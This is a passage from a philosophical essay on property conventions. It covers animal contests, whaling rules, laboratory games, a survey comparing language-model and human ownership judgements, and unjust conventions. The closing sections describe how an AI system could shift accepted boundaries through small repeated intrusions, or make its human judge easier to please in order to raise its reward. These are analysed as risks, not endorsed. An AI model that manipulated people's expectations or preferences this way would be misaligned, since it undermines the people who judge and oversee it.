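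Researchers have rarely found the reverse rule in nature. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) cites a survey of 100 papers on animal contests, in which 84 species followed the holder's rule and one followed the reverse. One explanation is that the simple model ignores later contests. Under the reverse rule, a newcomer who takes the strip on Monday becomes the holder and has to give it to the next arrival on Tuesday. If nobody keeps a strip long enough to graze it, winning it is no longer worth 4. In later models, the reverse rule can sometimes survive despite this problem.

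In the other explanations, possession is more than a label because holders differ from newcomers in ways that affect who wins. The holder may have won the place by being the better fighter. A holder who already knows where the best grass grows also has more at stake, because losing the place would mean learning a new one, while a newcomer has to learn a place either way. People also tend to value a thing more once they have it, which economists call the endowment effect. If any of these explanations is right, holders would often win even without a convention, because they are stronger or try harder.

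Lewis's definition of convention requires an alternative that would have served as well. If holders usually win because they fight better, respecting possession is partly a matter of predicting who would win a fight, so a rule favoring challengers might not have served as well.

In Sugden's account of conventions, the fact that settles a contest should also be easy to see and hard to dispute, because the rule prevents fights only when both players read the situation the same way. Suppose each neighbour has an independent one in ten chance of being wrong about who came first. In 9% of contests both think they are the holder and fight, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.55. If each is wrong one time in five, both fight in 16% of contests and the average falls to 1.2, which is no better than if they had no rule and fought at random.

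Occupying a strip of land usually meets Sugden's requirement, because anyone can see whose cows are on it. A rule based on desert usually fails it, because two neighbours could argue for years over which of them had worked harder, and each would have a motive to overstate their own work. Even first arrival can be disputed, as in Hume's example of the two messengers at the city gate.

### The butterfly that always won

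For some years the best evidence that animals use possession as an arbitrary rule came from the zoologist Nick Davies's study of speckled wood butterflies. Sridhar (2018) interviewed Davies about the study in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. In the summer of 1976, Davies spent about five weeks in a wood near Oxford watching male butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and chase off other males, and marked several hundred of them.

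Davies first checked that the males were defending the patches by removing owners. Each time, another male came down from the treetops and took over the sunspot. He next kept some owners in the net until a replacement had settled, and then released them. The replacement won every contest after a brief spiralling flight, although it had been there for only a few minutes and Davies had expected the old owner to throw it out. To check whether captivity had weakened the old owners, he released some onto empty sunspots, which they quickly took back. The paper appeared in 1978 with the phrase "the resident always wins" in its title, and theorists eagerly took it up as an example of a dispute settled by a fact unrelated to strength.

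Later studies did not support this. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed the same species fighting aggressively over sunspots. Contests averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days, which is long for animals thought to be following a rule. According to Leimar and McNamara, field observers also found that an owner who voluntarily left a sunspot and returned to find another male there usually recaptured it. In a large outdoor cage, males who had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it. Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this butterfly.

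Researchers are less sure what does decide the contests. Davies doubts the suggestion that the resident wins because the sun has warmed him, since the males in the treetops were in the sun too. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that more active males tended to win when neither male had a prior claim, while age and body form made little difference.

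Davies now thinks he accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly. He prefers the explanation that sunspots were plentiful that summer and most males got one eventually, so a sunspot wasn't worth a long fight. A sunspot does have some value, though. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) put virgin females in an enclosure with one sunspot and two males, and the male who held the sunspot got about twice as many matings. If Davies is right, fights should last longer when such places are scarce, and he says later studies found that they did.

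Possession is more clearly a matter of degree in birds. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs temporarily removed resident pairs, let replacements move in and then released the residents. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. Their hold strengthened gradually, as one would expect if they were learning the ground and coming to value it, whereas under a pure possession rule ownership would switch at a single moment.

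The animal evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the theory once seemed to offer. Holders tend to win in a great many species, but mostly because they are stronger or more motivated. It is much harder to show that any animal gives way only because another came first.

### Whales and harpoons

People can talk about their rules, and whalers made some where no state could enforce them. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied British and American whalers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who hunted in the open sea, where two boats often chased the same whale. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) summarises two of their rules. British crews off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and rarely dive. Under their rule, known as "fast-fish, loose-fish", a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line joined them, and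 anyone could take a whale that broke free.

American crews hunted sperm whales, which swim faster and could drag an attached boat under, so they came to use a different rule, "iron holds the whale". The first crew to harpoon a whale owned it, even with no line attached, as long as they kept up the pursuit. Ellickson argued that whalers arrived at the least wasteful rules for the animals they hunted. His evidence fits this imperfectly, since the rules varied with the fishing ground and not strictly with the species. *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (2013) revisits Ellickson's case and credits the rules to courts instead of whalers.

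Wilson and colleagues tested the idea on 144 American undergraduates who, as far as the researchers could tell, knew nothing about whaling. Each player steered a stick figure on a screen and threw lines at moving circles worth a dollar each. Players worked in pairs for 13 rounds and then in groups of six for another 13. If two players caught the same circle, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents was lost, so throwing at a circle someone else had already hooked was wasteful. A plain line cost 10 cents. For 20 cents, a player could buy a line that stained the circle in their own colour. The stain was useful only for claiming the circle later if it got away.

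Six groups hunted easy prey, which a first throw landed three times in four, and six hunted faster prey, which it landed one time in four. The researchers expected the groups with easy prey to follow the fast-fish rule and those with faster prey to start staining circles, but all six groups with faster prey mostly bought plain lines instead. With easy prey, three groups settled into a rule and averaged 1.8 wasteful throws a round, while the other three fell into a free-for-all and averaged 8.0, with no group in between.

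In each of the three successful groups, someone had proposed the rule in the chat room. One player wrote, "First tag first serve!" and the others agreed. The software did not enforce the rule, but the chat made it common knowledge.

The researchers then ran a version with twelve players at a time. After the paired rounds, they put the three pairs who had poached least into a "civil" group and the other three into a "rude" group, without telling the players. Over six later rounds, the civil groups averaged 9.3 wasteful throws and the rude groups 29.3. There were only six groups of each kind, and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. One of the rude groups also became orderly after a bad start. Still, the mix of players appears to have mattered as much as the type of prey.

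Halfway through the players' time together, the researchers switched the prey from easy to hard, again without warning. On average, poaching in the civil groups began to rise again, and the change was clear in three of the six. A player in one of them wrote, "Just keep to the old rules". Players did not adopt the staining rule in greater numbers, although it would have suited the new prey better. A possession convention can thus lapse among people who have been following it happily, because what they are dividing has changed, and a more suitable rule may be slow to replace it.

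### What makes a fact decisive

Whether a possession rule appears depends on how much there is to fight over. In DeScioli and Wilson's (2011) *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, participants foraged and fought on screen for food they could exchange for cash. Whoever arrived first was more likely to win a fight when the food was clustered. When it was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and first arrivals had no such advantage. This fits Hume's point about scarcity.

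Fabbri and colleagues tested more directly whether any visible fact would serve to settle a dispute. They had 474 people, mostly students at an Italian university, play a version of the Hawk–Dove game in groups of six for 30 rounds, with opponents drawn at random from the group each round. The prize was 50 tokens and a fight cost 100. The instructions called the two choices "A" and "B" and never mentioned property or possession.

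The five versions differed in what distinguished the two players. In three of them, one player already held the tokens when the contest began, having got them by luck, by winning a short treasure hunt, or by doing better at a tedious task of moving sliders on a screen. In the other two, nobody held the tokens, and one player was labelled "red" and the other "blue". The computer assigned these colours at random in one version and according to who had won the treasure hunt in the other.

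When someone held the tokens, players moved towards the holder's rule and never towards its opposite. They followed it most firmly when the holder had earned the tokens. With random colours, only one of the 15 groups settled into a clear pattern, but colours that players had earned worked about as well as possession.

To avoid fights, the players needed a fact that each of them expected the others to take as a reason, such as possession or having won a contest. A random colour was not enough, even though it is easy to see, nobody can dispute it, and by Sugden's requirement it was in theory an ideal way to prevent fights.

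Hume left merit out of his rules, but in the laboratory a computer judged merit and both players saw the result, so they had nothing to quarrel over. The experiment cannot show how far the players already held the rule before they took part. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that possession may be "culturally loaded" for students who have lived with property all their lives, although they note that young children also defend what they hold.

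### Forty-two disputes

In these experiments, both players could see who held the tokens or had hooked the circle. An AI system meant to respect people's boundaries will often have a harder task, because it has to work out from a description who owns something, and different people may read the same facts differently. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people's readings differ.

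The researchers wrote 42 short disputes, each with two to four claimants. In one, a walnut falls onto B's land from an overhanging branch of a tree on A's land. In another, someone weaves a rabbit out of grass that another person supplied. Others involve lost property that someone else has kept, gifts whose purpose fell through, and clubs that split up. For each dispute, respondents divided 100 points among the claimants according to how much the thing belonged to each. The researchers asked for intuitive judgements and told people not to consult outside sources.

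The respondents were 108 adults recruited online in China and 24 configurations of language models from several developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Each configuration answered every question five times in Chinese, for a total of 5,040 answers, compared with 4,536 from the people.

To compare two answers, Xiao and colleagues calculated what share of the total one respondent would have to move to match the other. If I split 100 points 70/30 between two claimants and you split them 50/50, I would have to move 20 points to match you, so our distance is 0.2 and our similarity is 0.8. Across all 42 disputes, the average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models.

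On that measure, a model differed from a person about as much as another person did. But that is a large difference, since a typical pair of people differed by 30 points in 100. The models also differed from people in systematic ways, including by splitting things more evenly. On a scale from 0, where one claimant gets everything, to 1, where all get the same, the models averaged 0.788 and the people 0.506. With two claimants, those values correspond to splits of roughly 76 to 24 and 89 to 11.

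The researchers also sorted the disputes by whether respondents shared one judgement, formed distinct camps or scattered. People shared a judgement in 18 disputes, formed camps in 14 and scattered in 10. Models shared a judgement in 28, formed camps in 5 and scattered in 9. The two sets of camps never coincided. In 11 of the 14 disputes where people formed camps, the models all converged on a single answer.

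| Dispute | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person forges a sword from another's iron | The maker | Two camps, at 14 and 70 | One view, at 70 |
| A couple share a tent that one of them bought | The buyer | Two camps, at 51 and 100 | One view, at 70 |
| The phone company gives one user's number to another by mistake | The first user | Three camps, at 0, 50 and 100 | One view, at 25 |
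| One person digs up amber, a wave takes it, another picks it up | The later finder | One view, at 100 | Two camps, at 40 and 70 |
| One person inherits a cottage, another lives in it and repairs it for years | The heir | One view, at 89 | One view, at 45 |

The amber case, much like Hume's city gate, tests first possession. The first finder had completely uncovered the amber but had not yet picked it up. The people surveyed did not think uncovering it was enough, and gave it to whoever first had it in hand. Every camp of models gave the first finder a substantial share. The cottage case resembles one for Hume's rule of prescription, except that the heir still has the papers. People strongly favoured the heir, while the models leaned slightly towards the occupant.

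The neighbours' opinion may partly explain that gap. In the cottage dispute, the neighbours have gradually come to regard the occupant as the owner. Xiao and colleagues compared disputes that differed in whether other people recognised the later holder as the owner. The models gave later holders 16 points more when others recognised them, while people gave them about 4 points less. Such recognition matters a good deal in theories of convention, and this evidence suggests that it influences the models more than it influences people. The comparison is rough because the disputes also differed in other ways.

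People and models both gave the maker a smaller share when the materials were more valuable, but the models reduced it less. From the grass rabbit to a necklace made of someone else's gold, the maker's share fell by 43 points among people and by 21 among models. When one person owned a companion robot and another looked after it, the models gave the carer more than people did. The models also gave the robot's carer slightly more than a plant's carer, while people gave the plant's carer more.

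### Which convention is "the" convention?

An AI system told to follow "the" convention about who owns what would have had a single human judgement to follow in only 18 of these 42 disputes. We can infer little from this figure about everyday life, where ownership is often obvious, because Xiao and colleagues chose cases in which the claims conflict. But it does suggest that convention gives no single answer in many of the cases where a boundary constraint most needs one.

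Agreement among models does not reliably show when that has happened. A developer might check an AI system's judgement by asking several other models and proceeding if they agree. In the dispute over the sword, they would have agreed on 70 points for the maker, and the developer would not have learned that a whole group of people thought the sword belonged mainly to the owner of the iron.

Splitting the difference doesn't help much either. When the couple with the tent separate, one group of people thinks the tent belongs to both of them about equally, and the other thinks it belongs entirely to the buyer. The models' answer of 70 points matches neither view. A boundary constraint also has to turn shares into permissions. If the buyer's former partner asks a household robot to fetch the tent, the robot has to either fetch it or refuse, even if the partner's share is 30%. It would do better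 to recognise that people disagree about such cases and ask the buyer first. Asking is little trouble when the buyer answers, but it gives anyone with a plausible claim a say over what happens to the thing.

The study asked people who they thought owned a thing, but a convention in Lewis's sense depends on what people expect of one another. Someone may feel that the sword belongs to its maker and still know that smiths in the district always hand the work to whoever brought the iron. People with different intuitions can therefore share a convention, especially where a law settles the matter, and the study had told participants not to give a legal answer. To find out whether a convention exists, a researcher would have to ask each person what the others would say, or watch what people do. Xiao and colleagues also did not test whether the models' answers predict how the models would act as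 agents.

All the people in the study were recruited in China, so the similarity of 0.700 measures agreement within one country. People from several countries might agree less. The study also cannot show whether the models depart from human judgement in general or only from the judgement of these participants. Models that learned largely from English-language text might be closer to people in Canada or Britain, who might judge the same cottage differently.

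Qwen 3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came closest to the participants overall, which could hint at an effect of nationality. Its distance from their answers was 0.187, compared with an average of 0.336 across the models. But Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are also Chinese, scored 0.314 and 0.320, little better than average, and the researchers did not run all the models with the same settings. To separate nationality from other factors, researchers would need to put the same 42 disputes to people in several countries.

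## When the convention is unjust

A convention may be unjust even when everyone agrees on what it is. Suppose people in the district have accepted for generations that the western neighbour keeps nine of the meadow's ten strips and the eastern neighbour keeps one. If the eastern neighbour claims two, they fight, and he loses the strip he had. So he claims one every summer, and anyone watching the cattle would see a stable boundary. An AI system that took its boundaries from convention would keep his cattle off the ninth strip as firmly as it kept the western neighbour's cattle off the tenth.

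He could try to break the convention by claiming five strips and holding out. Each summer they fought, he would lose the use of one strip and she would lose the use of nine, so she seems to have more reason to give way. But if his strip is all that feeds his family and she has a second farm, she can hold out for years, while he would have to give way within one.

### How labels make unequal splits stable

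In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor asks how such splits could arise among people who start out alike. The book mainly uses a smaller version of the demand game, which O'Connor also describes in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022). Two people divide ten units, and each asks for three, five or seven. They learn from experience, so demands that bring in more units become more common.

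If everyone in a population treats everyone else alike, they usually all end up asking for five. The other stable result is a mixture in which four-sevenths of people ask for seven and the rest ask for three. Everyone averages only three in this mixture, because people who ask for seven often meet one another and get nothing. Equal division has an advantage here because two people can follow it without having to tell each other apart.

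O'Connor then gives each person a label, such as green or yellow, and lets people ask for different amounts depending on the other person's label. Greens may still divide things equally among themselves. But between the groups, it is also stable for all greens to ask for seven and all yellows for three, or the other way round. If the greens ask for seven, a yellow who asks a green for five gets nothing.

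The label plays the same role as first possession in a contest over a strip. But a newcomer under a possession rule may be the holder in a later contest, while a yellow has the same label in every encounter. O'Connor reports that in models by Popa and colleagues, unequal splits disappeared when people could change their labels, because the poorer group joined the richer one. Unequal splits also became less likely when labels were hard to read.

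### Being outnumbered

The relative size of the groups can affect which one gets the larger share. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner simulated two groups whose members could ask for four, five or six units out of ten. When the groups were the same size, nearly 60% of the simulations ended in equal division, and each group got the larger share in half of the rest. When one group made up 1% of the population, about 62% of the simulations ended with the minority getting four and the majority six, and fewer than 7% ended with the reverse. The groups had identical preferences and abilities, and neither was prejudiced against the other.

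According to Bruner, this happens because the minority learns faster. Its members deal with the majority all the time, while most members of the majority rarely meet anyone from the minority. Early on, when demands are still fairly random, the minority does best by asking for four, which is compatible with anything the other side demands. The majority then slowly learns to ask for six. Bruner calls this a cultural "Red King" effect, after cases in biology where the species that evolves more slowly does better.

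Whether the effect appears depends on how unequal the possible shares are. The table shows what each demand earns on average if the other person is equally likely to make any of the three.

| Possible demands | Asking for the smallest share | Asking for half | Asking for the largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 3, 5 or 7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
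| 1, 5 or 9 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Asking for the smaller share works better when the choice is between four and six, but asking for the larger share works better when it is between one and nine. In the second case, a group that learns quickly is more likely to learn to ask for a lot. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found this reversal in simulations where the smallest share was one or two. The reversal was weak because most of those simulations ended in equal division. Being outnumbered would therefore not be enough to explain a nine–one split of the meadow.

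O'Connor also found conditions that turned the effect back against the minority. One was risk aversion, which is common among people with little to fall back on and makes a small but certain share more attractive. Another was a slight suspicion of strangers, which led people to make a high demand when they first met someone from the other group. With two minority members in a population of twenty, and possible shares of three, five and seven, the chance that the majority ended up with seven rose from 20% to about 85% as this suspicion increased.

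Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin found some experimental support for the effect. In 14 trials with 112 participants, members of minority groups ended up with less than members of majority groups. But in their review of *The Origins of Unfairness* (2020), Watkins and Smead argue that the effect probably explains few real injustices, because it depends on particular payoffs and ways of learning and doesn't fit cases like apartheid, where a minority oppressed the majority. They think power and precedent usually explain more.

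### Being able to walk away

O'Connor's models represent power as a better fallback if bargaining fails. Suppose the western neighbour expects other people to ask for either three or seven, and bargaining fails if both sides ask for seven. If she then gets nothing, asking for seven is better than asking for three as long as the chance that the other person asks for seven is below four in seven. If she has a fallback worth two, asking for seven is better as long as that chance is below four in five. She therefore has reason to keep asking for seven at a higher risk of failure, which makes her neighbour more likely to learn to ask for less.

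This advantage can grow, because a group that does well now has a better fallback later. It can also spread to people who have no power. In a model by LaCroix and O'Connor, people who had learned to give way to a few powerful members of a group also gave way to its other members.

Nobody in these models seizes anything or breaks an agreement. O'Connor uses this to argue against the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution is just if it came about by just steps. A long series of freely made offers can leave one group with less for no good reason. An AI system therefore couldn't tell whether a boundary was fair by checking that nobody had used force to establish it.

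Once an unequal split is stable, telling people that it is unfair may change little, because anyone who changes their demands alone loses out. O'Connor concludes that many people have to change their demands together, which is one reason social change so often involves protest. A strict boundary constraint could make such coordinated change harder. When Black students sat down at whites-only lunch counters in the American South in 1960, they crossed a boundary set by local convention, and police in many cities arrested them for trespass.

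### People whom the convention leaves out

In all these models, the poorer group still takes part and keeps its small share. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), the philosopher Charles Mills described a worse case, in which white people agreed on how to treat one another and excluded everyone else from the agreement. O'Connor acknowledges that models in which both groups bargain freely do not capture this.

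Hume's theory allows such exclusion. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would be bound "by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, and would keep what they held only as long as we allowed it. This follows from his account of justice as mutual restraint, since people would gain nothing by restraining themselves towards creatures who could never harm them.

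Hume says this is plainly our situation with regard to animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of America "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward them as toward animals, and so to disregard justice and even humanity. The wording suggests he thought the Europeans were mistaken, but on his theory their mistake was to overestimate their own superiority. If they had been right, they could have been cruel to the people they dispossessed but not unjust.

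Kind treatment is also a poor substitute for a boundary. A kind owner may feed a dog well and still decide where it sleeps, whom it meets and whether it has puppies. Beings who depended entirely on an AI system's kindness might live comfortably but have no say over their own lives.

### Two court cases about land

In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court chose between two titles to land in Illinois. One side traced its title to purchases from the Illinois and Piankeshaw peoples before American independence. William M'Intosh had bought the land from the United States government, and the court ruled in his favour.

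Chief Justice John Marshall explained that the European powers, to avoid fighting one another over America, had agreed that discovery gave a title against other Europeans. The people already living there kept a right to occupy their land, but could sell it only to the discovering government or its successor. Marshall conceded that it might seem extravagant to treat the discovery of an inhabited country as a conquest. But if people had acquired and held a country under that principle, and most property there depended on it, he wrote, the principle "becomes the law of the land, and cannot be questioned".

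Among Europeans, this was an effective possession convention based on who had arrived first. Indigenous peoples had arrived long before any European, but they had no part in making the rule, and it gave their possession a lower status. Marshall defended the rule on the grounds that too many people now relied on it, which is a reason to keep almost any established convention.

Colonial law in Australia went further and treated the land as if nobody had owned it. In 1982 Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people from the Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait, challenged this in court. Their families had long gardened plots whose boundaries the islanders recognised. The Meriam already had a boundary constraint of their own, because their traditional law, associated with the god Malo, forbade people to touch what was not theirs or walk onto other people's land.

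In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia ruled six to one that the islanders' title to their land had survived annexation. Justice Gerard Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, called the old refusal to recognise such rights "unjust and discriminatory". He also held that governments could extinguish native title by validly granting the land to someone else, which left most settlers' titles secure.

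The settlers and the Meriam each had a stable convention about who owned the islands. The judges could not use either convention to decide which one to follow, so they needed other grounds. Brennan relied partly on equality before the law and on international human rights standards. Those standards had limits in practice, since the judgment protected the Meriam but did not return the land that earlier governments had granted to settlers elsewhere.

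### Can a community be wrong to withhold personhood?

In Hume's example and in both court cases, the dispute was partly about whose possession counted. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a general answer. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers. The reasons may be practical. Maritime law, for example, lets a court "arrest" a ship and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, because its owners may be hard to reach. In 2017 New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor.

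The rights and responsibilities of personhood can be assigned separately. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might be able to sign contracts and face penalties without having a vote. This separation has an ugly precedent in the slave law of the American South, which held enslaved people responsible for crimes as persons but let owners sell them as property.

Leibo and colleagues note that Aristotle did not regard women or slaves as legal persons who could take part in the life of the city. Suppose an enslaved woman in ancient Athens says that she is a person. If personhood is whatever the community confers, her statement is false as a description of her status. Leibo and colleagues would interpret it as an emphatic political claim about which obligations should take priority. This reading makes sense of her protest, but her owner can claim just as emphatically that she is not a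 person.

To decide between them, we need a way to judge the community's choice. Leibo and colleagues say that people should debate and change the bundle in light of its practical consequences. But slavery was useful to slaveholders, so we also have to decide whose interests count. If only the interests of recognised members count, the community may have done nothing wrong by excluding her. If her interests count too, she had a claim on the community before it conferred any status on her, so that claim can't come from the conferral.

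Leibo and colleagues accept the authority of constitutions and human rights law, which they regard as settlements that institutions have enacted. Someone who holds their view can therefore accuse a community of breaking its own promise of equality. Leibo and colleagues also point out that all sides in disputes over personhood have appealed to absolute metaphysical truths, so believing in such truths doesn't guarantee better treatment. These are good points, but the first is little help to a critic of a community that never promised equality, and the second doesn't show that the community's refusal is acceptable.

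### Can a convention protect people who give nothing back?

Conventions do not have to exclude the weak. Critics of theories that base justice on mutual advantage, including the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, argue that these theories leave out people who cannot contribute, such as some people with severe disabilities. Vanderschraaf calls this the vulnerability objection. He argues in *Strategic Justice* (2019) that the objection depends on the assumption that people must contribute to benefit, and that a convention for mutual advantage can do without this requirement.

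In a simplified example, a person loses 1 point by giving help and gains 3 by receiving it. Able people give and receive help, while vulnerable people can only receive it. Everyone follows the rule "help anyone in good standing", and anyone who breaks it loses their own good standing. If able people help one able person and one vulnerable person for each time they receive help, they gain 3 points and lose 2. Refusing to help the vulnerable person would save them 1 point now, but they would lose all the help they might need later. As long as they care enough about the future, they will help someone who can neither repay them nor retaliate, because other able people would punish a refusal.

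So Hume was too quick to conclude that justice towards the powerless could never take hold. But a rule that excludes vulnerable people is also an equilibrium in this example. Able people would help only one another and gain 2 instead of 1 for each time they gave and received help. The inclusive rule would break down if there were so many vulnerable people that an able person had to help four times for each time they received help. Self-interested people can sustain an inclusive convention, but they need some other reason to choose it over one that benefits them more.

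In *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), the political philosopher Laura Valentini argues that social norms can bind us because other people are committed to them, and respecting people includes respecting their commitments. This offers an answer to Gilbert's question about why anyone ought to follow a convention. But Valentini accepts that morality limits convention from outside, so a norm can bind us in this way only if it is morally permissible.

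On this view, a visitor who ignored the boundaries of the Meriam gardens would wrong the people who upheld them, even if other boundaries would have been just as good. Breaking a norm that made some people the property of others would not wrong its supporters, however many there were. The nine–one meadow is a harder case because the poorer neighbour may go along with the custom only to avoid starving, while the rest of the district sincerely supports it. Whether the custom binds him depends on how much inequality morality permits, and the idea of respecting commitments doesn't settle that.

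### Stealing from outsiders

Critch's argument that very different civilisations would recognise stealing as bad might seem to supply such a limit without a separate moral theory. Critch says the norm applies at every scale, so a group that forbids theft only among its own members applies it too narrowly. Groups do better if they don't steal from each other, just as people within a group do, because groups also belong to a larger system that can gain from trade or destroy itself through conflict.

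A commenter on Critch's essay objected that it combines two questions. Asked separately, people might be expected to answer that stealing from the ingroup is bad and stealing from the outgroup is good. Critch disagreed about the outgroup, but allowed that most beings might call stealing from the outgroup the better of the two if forced to choose. The commenter replied that law is harder to enforce at larger scales, so groups may find it harder than individuals to escape a pattern of conflict.

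The history behind *Johnson v. M'Intosh* partly supports both of them. European states extended a norm against taking from one another beyond their own borders, as Critch's argument predicts. But they applied it to the rivals they feared and gave Indigenous nations much weaker protection.

### Agents too strong to need anyone

Another commenter doubted that such norms would stop very powerful beings from trampling much weaker ones. Coordination norms make sense between agents of roughly similar power, who can help or hurt one another. It is less clear why a civilisation that could take whatever it wanted would apply them to people, when people don't apply them to grass. Critch replied that grass may matter very little but still more than nothing. This doesn't resolve the doubt, because a being that gave people almost no weight could still take nearly everything they had.

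Critch also suggested that sentient beings would want a norm of mercy towards the powerless as a kind of insurance, because anyone strong today may be weak tomorrow. This argument gives an agent less reason for restraint if it is confident of staying strong. Critch thinks most beings would recognise the norm but is much less confident that they would follow it.

Vanderschraaf's inclusive rule has the same weakness. It works because able people need one another's help, and an AI system that needed nobody's help would lose nothing by losing its good standing. Discussing the fear that a powerful AI system would ignore every boundary, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that only hard power and ethics could make a boundary hold in such a world. A strong enough AI system can learn from convention where a boundary lies, but its reason for respecting the boundary has to come from its own values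 or from outside control.

### When to disregard a boundary

Before the American Civil War, law and custom in Georgia held that an enslaved person who ran away from a plantation was depriving the owner of property. An AI system that protected possessions as convention defined them would have helped return that person to the plantation. Since conventions can be this unjust, a theory of boundaries should also include criteria for when to disregard a spurious boundary.

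Carlsmith offers part of an answer. People usually have no business interfering with what others do in their own homes, but they may step in to stop a parent from abusing a child, and some abuses inside a country can justify crossing its border. Crossing one boundary is often justified because someone inside it is violating another. This explains why a plantation's fence should not protect slavery, provided that we already recognise the enslaved person's body as having its own boundary, which the slaveholders' convention denied. The principle also doesn't help the neighbour with one strip, since the woman with nine is doing nothing to anyone on her land. Carlsmith acknowledges that the ethics of boundaries is far from settled, including the question of when something becomes someone's.

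Another possible test is the veil of ignorance, but *«Boundaries», Part 1* uses it only when there is no existing convention. The nine–one meadow already has a convention, so the test is never applied. Applying it first would make it possible to reject the custom, because people who didn't know which side of the meadow they would live on would be unlikely to risk getting one strip, unless the larger share came with some larger need. Someone would still have to decide who belongs behind the veil. If only Europeans had been there, they might well have chosen the discovery rule.

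### How much work the outside standard does

Anyone who holds the convention view therefore needs a standard that doesn't depend on convention. Without one, they can report that people accept a nine–one split or that a community treats some people as property, but they have no grounds for objecting. Appealing to a wider convention, such as international human rights law, doesn't solve the problem, because that convention could have been unjust too.

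The outside standard and local convention can work together, as they did in *Mabo*. The principle that the law should not discriminate by race explained why Meriam possession counted, but Meriam custom was needed to establish which family held which garden. Similarly, a standard of fairness might rule out nine strips for one neighbour and one for the other, but permit equal halves, a yearly exchange of larger and smaller shares, or a line along the stream. The neighbours would still need a convention to choose among these.

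Convention, however, helps very little in deciding who counts. A community's agreement to exclude someone can't be the evidence that the exclusion was right. We have to rely almost entirely on the outside standard, and a mistake about it affects every boundary the excluded person might have had.

A boundary constraint is therefore less modest than it first appeared, because its designers need at least some moral standard to identify the boundaries worth protecting. But an AI system that revised every convention it considered unfair would bring back much of the danger the constraint was meant to avoid, since the system might be wrong about fairness and too powerful for anyone to correct.

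Designers could limit that danger by distinguishing between refusing to enforce a boundary and overriding it. A system could refuse to help return a runaway slave without claiming authority to redistribute Georgia's estates. In the meadow, it could decline to drive the poorer neighbour's cattle off the ninth strip and leave the district to argue about a new line. The system would still be taking a side to some degree, because people may soon ignore a boundary that nobody will enforce.

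## How a convention can be manipulated

A convention lasts because people expect one another to follow it, so changing those expectations also changes the boundaries it sets. An AI system that takes its boundaries from convention has to stay within them, but if different boundaries would suit it better, it has a reason to change what people expect. People have always had the same reason, but a person can influence only a few neighbours at a time, while an AI system may deal with a whole district every day.

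### A line that follows the cattle

Suppose the custom gives each neighbour five strips, and every summer the western neighbour lets her cattle graze half a strip past the line. The eastern neighbour grumbles but puts up with it, and people's idea of where the line runs shifts a tenth of the way towards the place the cattle reached. If L is this summer's accepted line and C is how far the cattle go, next summer's line is

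L + 0.1(C − L).

If C is always half a strip beyond L, the line moves by a tenth of that distance, or 0.05 of a strip, each summer. After twenty summers it lies just past the sixth strip, and after a hundred the eastern neighbour has no strips left. The tenth is arbitrary, and doubling it would halve these times.

The drift continues only if she measures each crossing from the new line. If her cattle always stopped at the same spot, half a strip into his original land, the line would move towards that spot, by about 0.44 of a strip in twenty summers, but never pass it. A careless neighbour therefore does limited harm, and the danger comes from one who treats each new line as the starting point. An AI system that aimed to stay within half a strip of whatever line people currently accept would do this, even if nobody had designed it to gain land.

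The eastern neighbour has an understandable reason for putting up with it. In the demand game, contesting the half strip means a fight in which both lose the summer's grazing, so he would give up five strips to save half of one. He faces a similar choice every summer, but his losses add up. Counting the half strip and the ground already lost as the line shifted, they pass five strips' worth of grazing in the eighth summer and reach 19.5 by the twentieth. He would have lost less by fighting once at the start if that had settled the matter, but he could not be sure that it would.

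A system that strictly obeyed its boundary constraint would never cross a boundary in the first place. But people overlook small intrusions, and a system that learns boundaries from their reactions may mistake silence for permission. It could also persuade people to change their expectations, without crossing any boundary.

### Changing the standard of judgement

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a closely related problem, in which an AI system can change the preferences of the person who judges it. Their model gives the person a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions. The system's action at each step can alter both the world and θ. If the person judges each step by the preferences they have at that moment, the system maximises

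Σ R<sub>θₜ</sub>(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where s is the state of the world, a is the action and R is the reward. Because θ changes with the system's actions, the system can raise its total either by serving the person better or by making the person easier to please.

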